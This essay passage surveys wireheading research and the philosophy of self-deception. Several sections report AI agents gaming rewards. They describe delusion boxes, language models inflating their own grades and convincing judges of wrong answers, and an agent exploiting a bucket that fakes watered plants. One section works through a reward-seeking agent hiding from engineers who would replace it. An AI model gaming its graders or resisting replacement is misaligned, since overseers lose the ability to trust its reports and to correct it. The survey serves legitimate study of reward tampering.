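The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace its reward with 1, but it may not be sure that it has a box. Let *P* be its credence that it does, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step, even if it would get nothing in a world without one. Not trying is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if a world without a box would always give it the full reward. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

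*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

If the honest reward averages 0.6, this threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The agent may well start sooner, because both estimates are biased against using the box. For example, if it also expected 0.6 in a world without a box, it would try the box once *P* passed 0.6.

Each step of delay halves the value the goal-seeking agent gets from reaching its goal. Suppose it wants to see a rose open. Growing one takes 10 steps, but the box could show the whole event in 3. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1/2³ and growing the rose is worth 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/2⁷, which is less than 0.01. The agent would gain nothing by faking the event if the fake took as long as the real rose.

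The prediction-seeking agent tries to make as few errors as possible. Each wrong prediction rules out about half of what it still thought possible, so an environment with a prior probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10 errors to identify. Together, the environments that contain a delusion box have a larger prior probability, say 1/8, so the agent needs only about 3 errors to learn that it has a box. Once it considers this more likely than not, it makes the box output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops learning about the complicated world outside.

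Real language models can do something similar. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded a model for being certain of its own output. Two of the reward schemes led it to pad its answers with repetitive text, because it could easily be certain of such text.

The knowledge-seeking agent does the opposite. Its utility is minus the total prior probability of the environments it has not yet ruled out. With the same numbers, faking observations could never raise its utility above −1/8, because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself except that it has a box. By observing the real world, it can approach −1/1,024. Its utility depends on its own state of information, so in a sense its goal is about itself, but it can achieve that goal only by observing the world, not by taking a pill that makes it feel well informed.

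Simpler agents that seek novelty are easier to distract. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a television showing random noise and let it change the channel. The agent then learned its main task much more slowly.

Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems with proofs. Hibbard (2012) also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments look formal but are incomplete. For instance, Ring and Orseau's claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave the same way.

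An agent can use the delusion box without coming to believe anything false. The reward-seeking agent knows that it programmed the box, and it can fake the reward while letting the rest of each observation through, so its beliefs about the world can stay as accurate as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. If they know this, they lack information about the world but don't form false beliefs about it.

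### Why faking observations does not make an agent passive

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box is not harmless if the agent can die. In their second model, the agent's program is stored in the world, where other things can read and change it. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise.

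Ring and Orseau show that the reward-seeking agent and the survival-seeking agent behave identically in a simple case. The world can only leave the reward-seeking agent as it is or turn it into a "simpleton", which always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. The agent sets its reward to 1 while it is intact, and gets 0 once it is a simpleton. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when it survives, so the two agents have the same utility function in practice. The result also assumes that the agent already knows its environment and can still see what is happening while it fakes its reward. Ring and Orseau think that real reward-seeking agents could behave in much the same way under reasonable circumstances.

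Suppose such an agent plans 100 steps ahead, and there is a 0.5 chance that an engineer will replace its program after step 20. If it does nothing, it can expect a total reward of 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. If hiding reduced the chance to 0.1, it could expect 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 92. Hiding would not interrupt its rewards, because the box would keep running. Ring and Orseau also mention eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for an agent to protect itself.

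A false belief would harm this agent. If a pill made the agent certain that no engineer was coming, it would have no reason to hide and would be back to 60. Like the dopamine maximiser, it would not benefit from comforting beliefs about how safe its supply is, even though it doesn't care about the world for its own sake.

The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it can't watch for engineers without seeing things it may fail to predict. Suppose it looks at the real world one step in ten and gets half of those predictions wrong. It loses 5 percent of its utility, but if looking lets it hide in time, its expected utility is about 0.95 × 92 = 87, which is much better than 60. If the danger were small, it would do better not to look.

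A survival agent may also learn too little. Ring and Orseau imagine a world that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe or even useful.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that stays interested in the world. But most people who build an agent want it to do something besides learn. Hibbard proposes a way to give an agent other goals without making it want to fake its observations. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model.

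He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and that is what matters to him. When he watches a film, he sees and hears things that aren't happening, but he uses them to update his ideas about a fictional world, not about his dogs.

In one of his examples, a switch is either on or off. It takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. It can see the switch, but it can also make itself see whatever it likes. If it keeps watching the real switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it fakes what it sees, it has an even chance on every step and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its observations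 alone.

An agent with an observation goal, whose utility depended on whether its guess matched what it *saw*, would do the reverse. It could make itself see the position it had guessed and so get a utility of 1 every time.

Hibbard's agent avoids faking its observations because it needs the information, not because it dislikes illusions. In another of his examples, the world follows a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance of a disturbance at each step. If the agent doesn't look for 100 steps, the chance that the cycle is still undisturbed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so it has to keep checking. If the cycle were perfectly regular, the agent could learn the pattern once and would then have no reason to prefer real observations to fake ones, though it would still gain nothing from the fakes.

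This approach is difficult in practice because the designer has to say what the agent should value before anyone knows what its model of the world will look like. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find parts of its model that match the descriptions of John Smith and of health, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in every possible environment, and he supports it with examples rather than a general proof. He also says that the agent needs an accurate model, but he points out in his later note that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

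Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two designs to people offered Nozick's experience machine. A reward-seeking agent would plug in, but an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not. They add that a utility function may be very hard to write by hand if the goal is vague, such as making people happy, or if the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

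They therefore suggest that an agent should treat its rewards as evidence about what is valuable. This gives the agent an incentive to rig the evidence so that something easy appears valuable. To prevent this, they allow only actions for which the agent's reward predictions match its current beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose a chess-playing agent has a credence of 0.5 that a certain position counts as a win. If it rigged its sensor to report a win in that position, it would predict that report with probability 1 rather than 0.5, so it may not rig the sensor.

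The rule is a version of the principle that expected later credence equals present credence. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, seeing milk in the fridge should lead you to believe there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break the rule. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that follows the rule evaluates actions by their effects on the world rather than by the rewards it will see. They leave open how to choose the agent's starting credences about value so that honest actions reliably satisfy the rule.

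### Rewards based on what the agent believes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) develops Hibbard's idea for agents that receive rewards. Its example is an agent on a small grid that should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only the four squares nearest to it in one direction, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Certain squares let it add fake diamonds to its view. The easiest way for it to get a high reward is to fill its view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

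One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen. The reward function could then give a reward only if the agent took the exact steps that move the diamond into the goal area. But a designer who knew those steps could just program the agent to take them.

A more practical remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens remembers doing so, so seeing the picture gives it no evidence of a real diamond in front of it. It also has reason to keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off. In the example, trying to add a fifth picture removes them all, so to predict what it will see next, the agent has to know what is behind them. It therefore believes the goal area is empty, and a reward based on that belief is 0.

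Because the agent is rewarded for believing that there are diamonds in the goal area, it might manipulate its beliefs. Whether it does depends on which beliefs count toward the reward. Suppose the agent could either push one real diamond into the goal area or tape up four pictures of diamonds and erase its memory of doing so.

| Plan | Reward according to its later beliefs | Reward according to its present model |
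|---|---|---|
| Push one real diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Tape up four pictures and forget | 4 | 0 |

If the reward depended on whatever the agent came to believe, the agent would do best to forget, much like the man who wants to believe he is important. Everitt and colleagues instead have the agent use its present model to predict the results of each plan, and reward it for what that model represents. The present model predicts that after the forgetting there will be four pictures and no diamonds, so the agent, like the gardener who turns down the pill, has no reason to damage the model.

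An agent may want to prevent changes to its model if it foresees that its later self will act on the altered model, even when the designers are only trying to retrain it. For example, the old model might record 90 percent confidence in a claim as (0.9, 0.1), and the altered model might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that read the new record in the old way would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to damage or protect its model if it plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions. Designers could then improve the model without resistance, but the agent would also not guard it against accidents.

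These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The model has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a patron could read the agent's mind and reward it for a certain belief, as in the case of the red ball, changing the model could improve the world by the agent's own standard. The reward function has to stay fixed, or the agent might tamper with that instead. It also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes show whether the task is getting done, which they could not do if they never depended on where the diamonds were.

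### Language models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model can set its own reward, and begins with a simple proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always produces a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work produces at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that always manipulates gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), like the hedonistic agent that gives itself a utility of 1 for everything. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as it can gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − *r* less, so manipulation always earns more. If *r* is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and at most 9.6.

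The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and made responses more likely if they earned more reward than usual. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

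Llama's summaries show the effect most clearly. When its own grades set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.2. On average, its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. The model was therefore overconfident about its summaries even without control over the reward, and having that control added 0.37. For film reviews, the excess was only about 0.2 when the grades set the reward and almost zero when they didn't.

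The proof explains why the grades rose, but not why the work was worse than in the control condition. A model that gives itself full marks gets the same reward for a good answer as for a bad one, so the reward gives it no incentive to write good answers or bad ones. Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. These results also provide little evidence about belief, because a model can learn to write down a high grade without representing its answer as good. Such a model is more like the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box than like a person who has convinced himself that his work is good.

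### Models that learn to convince a judge

In later experiments, a model had to write answers that a judge would accept, rather than just award itself a high number. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems and then judge, without seeing the correct answers, whether its own were right. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation did not occur and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

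The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of models from three developers, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training, up from 44 percent before. The problem was severe partly because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason this way, it got most answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 10 points.

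Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before comparing the two almost removed the problem. It then accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers, even though it could see the other answer throughout. When Zhou told it only to recompute the answer before giving its verdict, it still accepted 72 percent. It seems that the model could solve these problems, but the answer in front of it had influenced its working.

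A separate judge can be fooled too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against fixed judges, in twelve combinations. The judges' acceptance rates rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded them, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57 to 91 percent while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. Judges that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones tended to be harder to fool.

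Wang also trained both models with rewards for correct answers. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, so the judges do seem to have limited its progress. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with accurate rewards, so it may have failed to improve under the judges just because it needed more training.

### Tests with a bucket and a button

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a game that closely resembles the delusion box. The player is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The visible reward depends on how the plants look, and a hidden score counts how many are actually watered. GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while one version of Qwen3 got 5.01 on both. The models received no explanation of the game's aim or rewards, so GPT-5-mini's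 gap could mean that it knowingly exploited the bucket or that it used the bucket without understanding what it did.

Metoyer tested an agent that cares about both its inner states and the world. It has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs that grow over time, and it gets a reward for relieving them. The agent's discomfort is the sum of the squares of its needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so discomfort starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in discomfort, so the total reward for relief in one attempt is the starting discomfort minus the final discomfort. This total can't exceed 0.75, however often the agent relieves its needs.

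Metoyer then added a button that sets all three needs to zero. An agent that only presses the button can get a total of at most 0.75, but one that presses it once or twice and also reaches the goal can get at least 1.46. So by its own standard, the agent should use the button and still do the task. Yet only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned to do the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The other 78 agents with the button kept their needs low and ended with a total of about 0.7.

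These agents' choices stayed almost random, and when their needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than chance, so they hadn't simply become addicted to it. The easy relief it gave apparently kept them from learning a better plan. Only 3 of 20 agents learned the task when each press carried a penalty of 0.01, but all 20 did when the penalty was 0.1.

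## Whether one can deceive oneself on purpose, and whether it is rational

The agents with a delusion box or a relief button had a device to rely on, as did the gardener with her pill. A man who wants to believe he is important usually has none. He has to mislead himself with the same mind that already knows the facts, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this on purpose.

### Two puzzles about self-deception

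When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim doesn't. If self-deception worked the same way, a man who deceived himself into believing that he is important would have to be both deceiver and victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that follow. The static puzzle concerns his state of mind. As the deceiver he believes that he is unimportant, and as the victim he believes the opposite, but it seems impossible to believe both consciously at once. The dynamic puzzle concerns the process, because a plan to fool someone usually fails once the victim knows about it, and the man can hardly be unaware of his own plan.

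Intentionalists hold that people deceive themselves on purpose, and some solve the puzzles by dividing the person over time. The encyclopedia's example is an official who has broken the law. She destroys the records and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing it. When investigators question her a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She never held both beliefs at once, and by the time her plan took effect she no longer knew about it. Others divide the mind itself, so that one part hides the truth from another. This also solves both puzzles, but we then have to explain how one part of the mind can carry out such a plan without the rest noticing.

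The official's method takes months, and self-deception is often much faster. Alfred Mele describes a philosopher who goes on believing that her article is excellent even as she reads sound criticisms of it in a rejection letter. He thinks that in such cases a desire biases how the person treats the evidence, and she ends up with a belief that is false and goes against her evidence. On his view, this requires neither a plan nor contradictory beliefs. Allison, for example, wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties, so she misreads the signs that the girl has them. She may think throughout that she is trying to find the truth.

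Desires don't bias every belief, and Mele explains the difference by how bad each possible error seems to the person. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Giving it up for no reason would be a serious loss to him, while wrongly thinking it harmless would matter little to him, so he demands much more evidence to believe that the farmers are exploited than to believe that they aren't. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly thinking the chocolate harmless could ruin his reputation, and he would take the evidence of exploitation more seriously even though he liked the chocolate just as much.

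Critics object that self-deceivers often seem to know the truth. Ellen, for example, says that she is doing well in biology, but she avoids looking at her marks and feels dread when her teacher emails her. Mele replies that merely suspecting the truth is enough to explain this behavior. That seems right, since someone with a credence of 0.7 that she is passing still has good reason to fear the email.

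Dana Nelkin thinks that the desire behind self-deception is always a desire to *believe* something, not a desire for it to be true. If Allison is biased toward believing that her daughter is doing well, the bias satisfies a desire to believe this. But it works against an external-state goal, such as wanting her daughter to do well, because the girl won't get help. Mele's account explains how people drift into comforting beliefs, but someone who is considering whether to manipulate her beliefs already has a plan, so she still faces the dynamic puzzle.

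### Williams's argument against believing at will

People can't decide to believe something the way they can decide to raise an arm. If someone offers you money to believe that there is a red ball in a closed box, wanting the money doesn't produce the belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nothing acquired at will could count as a belief, and that this inability is therefore more than a limitation of human psychology, such as our inability to blush at will.

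The lecture notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) find two arguments in the passage where he says this. One concerns the moment before the decision. Beliefs are supposed to represent how things are. If the man could believe at will, he could choose to believe that he was important whether or not it was true. Williams doubted that he could then seriously think of the state he was about to produce as a belief. The other argument concerns what happens afterwards:

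1. If the man could believe things at will, he could know that he had this ability.
2. To know this, he would have to be able to recognise some present belief as one that he had acquired at will.
3. He would then know that he had acquired it regardless of whether it was true.
4. Nobody can know this about a belief and still hold it on the same basis.
5. So he can't believe things at will.

Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, rejects both arguments. Against the first, he says that someone can think beforehand that he will be deluded and that he wants to be. Against the second, he imagines a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe things for which they already have some evidence, but always forget having done so. If a friend later tells a Credamite what he did, he usually loses the belief and then remembers willing it. He therefore knows from past cases that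 he has the ability, even though he never recognises a present belief as one he willed, so the second step is false.

Bennett adds that Williams's reasoning would also rule out acquiring beliefs through hypnosis, because a hypnotised person, like a Credamite, can't know that she holds a belief regardless of its truth. Williams accepted that hypnosis could produce beliefs. Yet Bennett is convinced that nobody can believe at will, and he admits that he has failed to explain why. In practice, someone who wants a false belief needs an indirect method. She can know about her plan when she makes it, but the Credamites' forgetfulness suggests that the method must keep this knowledge from undermining the belief later.

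### Indirect routes to a belief

Some indirect ways of acquiring a belief involve no deception. The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that someone who wants to believe that the lights are on can switch them on. This makes the belief true, so the evidence supports it.

Blaise Pascal gave more devious advice in the seventeenth century. He argued that faith in God was the best bet, since a believer would gain so much if God existed. He advised people who accepted the argument but couldn't believe to act like believers by going to mass and keeping pious company. According to Bennett, Pascal said that this would "dull your mind and make you believe". The method can work even if the convert remembers his plan, because he may conclude that God's grace led him to the truth by an odd route. He also doesn't have to keep deceiving himself, because habit and company shape his beliefs for him.

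Another method is to control what one notices. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception Won't Make You Happy* (2009) describes how someone could do this as a policy. The person works out what she feels insecure about, picks beliefs that would make her feel better, looks for evidence for them and ignores evidence against them. For example, if she rarely understands the books she reads, she can dwell on a clever remark she made the other day. The difficulty is that she must recognise unwelcome evidence well enough to avoid it.

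Memory can help people deceive themselves, as it did for the official. In *Motivated False Memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2015) model false memories as a way for someone to give her future selves more confidence. In their experiment, present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, was associated with flattering false memories but not with merely forgetting failures. The pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that anyone planned to misremember.

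### Behaving in a way that brings good news

People can also produce misleading evidence through self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly for what it would reveal about oneself. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) takes as its model an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told some that people with a dangerous heart condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the others the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, the participants repeated the test. Most lasted longer or shorter than before, depending on which they had been told suggested a healthy heart, although this could not improve their hearts. A minority later admitted that they had tried to influence the result, but their attempt had failed to reassure them, and they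 were pessimistic about their health.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish between what someone believes deep down, what she says she believes, and what she then feels to be true. She can't observe her deep beliefs directly, so she infers them partly from her own words and acts. The deception succeeds if she is unaware of her wish for good news, because she then takes her own words at face value, whereas being aware of the wish leads her to discount what she says.

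To test this, they showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters and asked whether each looked more male or more female. None of the students knew Korean. Each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group earned 2 cents. In a second round, the students guessed which sex each character would resemble before they saw it, then classified it. A correct guess and a correct classification each earned 2 cents. The students could only guess at random, but a student could feel that she had guessed correctly if she then classified the character to match. Some students competed for a $40 bonus for the most accurate classifications, and the rest competed for a $40 bonus for the most accurate guesses. Nobody received feedback until the end.

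The table shows how often each pattern of answers occurred. Each row also includes its mirror image, with "male" and "female" swapped.

| First round | Guess | Second round | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | Male | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Male | Female | Female | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Male | Male | Female | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Male | Female | Male | 27.8% | 24.3% |

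In the second row, students changed their minds in a way that made their guess look right. In the third, the change made their guess look wrong, which measures ordinary inconsistency. The difference was 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and 14.8 when it was for guessing. The bias was statistically significant in 53 percent of students with the classifying bonus and 73 percent of those with the guessing bonus, though it earned them no money. The most biased students were also the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2 percent, but their accuracy fell to 62.8 percent in the second. That cost them only about 7 cents each in payments for correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have deceived themselves if it had cost them more.

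Moderate bias seemed to feel better than extreme bias. Students became more confident after confirming a guess, and this effect was largest in those who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses. The most biased students confirmed 76 percent on average and gained no confidence from doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that such a high success rate was too high to be believable, though they didn't directly measure whether students were aware of their bias.

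Their model can explain why someone might keep saying things that she doesn't believe. Suppose a student has guessed "male" and then sees a character that she is sure, deep down, looks female. Let *c* be the value of a correct classification, *a* the value of a correct guess, and λ the weight she gives to good news. If she calls the character male, she loses *c*. If she confirms every guess, doing so tells her nothing, and her credence that she guessed correctly stays at 0.5. But admitting a mistake would lower it to 0. She should therefore call the character male if

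λ × *a* × 0.5 > *c*

If *a* is four times *c*, this is true once λ exceeds 0.5. She avoids proving to herself that she was wrong, without convincing herself that she was right. The most biased students confirmed their guesses very quickly, as we would expect if they weren't studying the characters for support. A habit of repeating the last answer would also explain the speed, but not why the bonus for guessing made the bias stronger.

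This may also explain why self-deceivers can be touchy. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work, who announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed, she threw a glass of sherry in his face.

### Reasons to cause a belief and reasons to hold it

If someone can produce a false belief in herself indirectly, doing so can be rational even when the resulting belief is not. In the earlier example, the patron would install irrigation if the gardener believed that a blue ball was red. Taking a pill to produce this belief is the act with the highest expected utility for the gardener, but her evidence still supports believing that the ball is blue.

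The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. The philosopher William James replied that we may let our hopes decide an important question if we can't avoid choosing and the evidence doesn't settle it. Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, points out that both assumed we can sometimes decide what to believe. He concludes that if we never can, no norms apply to forming beliefs at all. This seems too strong, because we can still ask whether someone's credences fit her evidence, just as we can ask whether her memory is accurate, even if she controls neither directly.

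On the evidence-only view, which Clifford's position suggests, the irrigation gives the gardener no reason to believe that the ball is red. On the opposite view, any benefit of holding a belief is a reason to hold it, so a large enough benefit could make it the belief she ought to have. Defenders of the evidence-only view reply that benefits are the wrong kind of reason. They say the irrigation gives her a reason to want the belief and to take the pill, but she can't work out what colour the ball is by thinking about irrigation.

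A defender of benefits as reasons for belief could say that we can have reasons we are unable to follow directly. Someone with an exam in the morning has a reason to be asleep by midnight, although she can't fall asleep just by deciding to. The other side will call this a reason to go to bed early. The wrong-kind-of-reason reply seems better to me in only one respect that matters here, which is that it distinguishes the value of a belief from the support for it, and these can vary separately. Both sides can accept that the gardener should take the pill.

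Practical concerns can also affect how much evidence someone needs before she acts. Suppose a woman remembers that her bank was open last Saturday. She can reasonably plan to go back this Saturday if little depends on it, but she should check if she would lose her house by being wrong. Her credence that the bank will be open can be 0.95 in both cases, and only the harm from a mistake differs. The patron's offer is different because it rewards a change in the credence itself.

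### Rationally making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case where it is rational to lose one's reason altogether. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him, for that reason, to kill them. Threats no longer influence the man, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he says and does under its influence is irrational.

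Parfit's other case involves a specific belief. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for her by threatening to blow them both up. The victim finds a way to make himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and a way to show her that he believes it. Suppose slavery is worth 10 to him, freedom 100 and death 0, and there is a 0.02 chance that she will threaten him anyway and carry out the threat. Acquiring the belief has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 = 98, so he should acquire it.

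If she does threaten him, giving in would still be worth 10 and ignoring her would be worth 0. The philosopher David Gauthier held that when it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, so the victim should ignore her. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues that a disposition can be worth acquiring even though it is irrational to act on it. Gauthier could answer that the victim would never have had such a good chance of freedom if he had been disposed to give in. That is true, and it gave the victim a reason to acquire the belief, but it doesn't make the belief true once the threat has come.

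### Whether a policy of self-deception brings happiness

The psychologist Shelley Taylor has argued since the 1980s that mild "positive illusions" about oneself are a normal part of mental health. Taylor and colleagues (2003) recount the evidence that she and Jonathon Brown had reviewed, including findings that people recall flattering information better than unflattering information, take credit for good outcomes, and rate themselves above their peers. Taylor holds that these illusions make people happier, more productive and better at coping with stress.

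Van Leeuwen argues that this work doesn't support a policy of self-deception. He thinks some of Taylor's examples aren't illusions. If confidence makes someone succeed, her belief that she would succeed was true. Someone who writes an overlong to-do list needn't believe she will finish it. He sometimes imagines being an Olympic athlete while he exercises, which motivates him without deceiving him. He also suspects that good moods cause flattering beliefs rather than the reverse, since many people who know they are clever or successful are unhappy.

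Later evidence partly supports Taylor. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples with a total of 126,916 people. Inflated self-views had a correlation of 0.18 with self-reported well-being, which accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in well-being between people. The correlation was 0.20 in studies that compared self-views with an outside measure, such as a test score. In ten studies that followed people over time, those with more inflated self-views also had higher later well-being, after controlling for their well-being at the start (an effect of 0.14). This counts against the idea that the whole connection comes from happiness leading people to inflate their self-views. People with inflated self-views also made a good impression on strangers, but not on people who had known them for a long time.

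But the falsehood of these beliefs may not be what helps. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared six hypotheses using data from 2,823 people. How positively people saw their own reasoning ability and vocabulary generally predicted their adjustment better than how much they overestimated these abilities. Suppose two people both think they would score 120 on a test, but one would really score 120 and the other 100. The finding suggests that they would be about equally well adjusted. Neither accuracy nor slight exaggeration seems to have a special benefit. This doesn't help the person who would score 100, though, because she would have to be wrong about her score to have a high opinion of it.

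None of these studies followed people who had set out to deceive themselves. Van Leeuwen distinguishes a general tendency to think well of oneself from self-deception, in which someone believes something against evidence she already has. He gives three reasons why a policy of self-deception will fail. False beliefs lead to bad decisions. Ignoring the evidence leaves her with constant low-level anxiety. And at best she gains pleasant feelings without the friends, health and activities she also wants.

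The last reason does not apply to someone whose only goal is to have a certain feeling or belief. The point about anxiety does apply to her, but Van Leeuwen acknowledges that no study has compared this anxiety with the pain of accepting the truth. The point also applies less to someone like the official, who has forgotten the evidence.

A defender of self-deception can try to avoid bad decisions by deceiving herself only about things she can't change. Van Leeuwen replies that such facts can matter to other decisions. A father can't change his son's natural talent for mathematics, but if he overestimates it, he may put the boy in a class that is too hard for him. More seriously, self-deception makes it harder to know where it is safe. To tell which of his son's difficulties he could help with, the father has to pay attention to exactly the evidence his policy tells him to ignore. This is a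 good objection to a habit of self-deception, but it has less force against a single change that someone chooses while she can still judge what depends on it.

### Whether serving desires justifies any self-deception

So far, we have judged each manipulation by how well it serves the agent's goals. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, thinks this standard justifies far too much. She is criticising the Humean conception of the self, on which reason only serves desire. On this conception, she argues, a belief can be rational because it accurately represents how to get what one wants, or because holding the belief is the best way to get it. If only satisfying desire matters, a useful belief can replace an accurate one whenever the two conflict.

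In one of her unpleasant examples, a man who wants security and status may surround himself with flatterers more efficiently if he believes he is looking for peers who recognise true worth. In another, a reviewer who rejects a manuscript and steals its ideas may do so more effectively if he believes he only wants to improve on the work of an inferior. By this reasoning, people could be justified in deceiving themselves about their perceptions, emotions, intentions and even desires.

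Piper is right that a standard based only on satisfying desires doesn't forbid self-deception as such. But "thoroughgoing" self-deception is usually a bad way to satisfy desires. Suppose flattery is worth 5 to the first man. If he mistakes his flatterers for good judges, he may also follow their advice, and a 0.2 chance of losing 40 that way is an expected loss of 8. He also needs accurate beliefs to work out which false ones would benefit him. A Humean can add that we can judge acts by their results without judging beliefs that way. The reviewer's belief about his motives conflicts with his evidence, however useful the belief is. This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that stealing the ideas is irrational, but that person is then objecting to the reviewer's goals.

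### Judging the change before and after

Suppose a woman who lives beside a river thinks there is a 0.1 chance of a flood in spring, which would lower her utility by 40. She can do nothing about it, and worrying through the winter would lower her utility by 2. A pill would make her certain that the river is safe. Afterwards she would be calm, and she would probably see nothing wrong with her new belief.

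Her later approval is no evidence that the belief is true, because she would give it whether or not a flood was coming. Pascal's convert is a harder case, because he and his earlier self each judge by their own beliefs and think the other mistaken. Going to mass and keeping pious company could produce faith even if there were no God, so his new confidence shouldn't persuade his earlier self unless he also found new evidence along the way.

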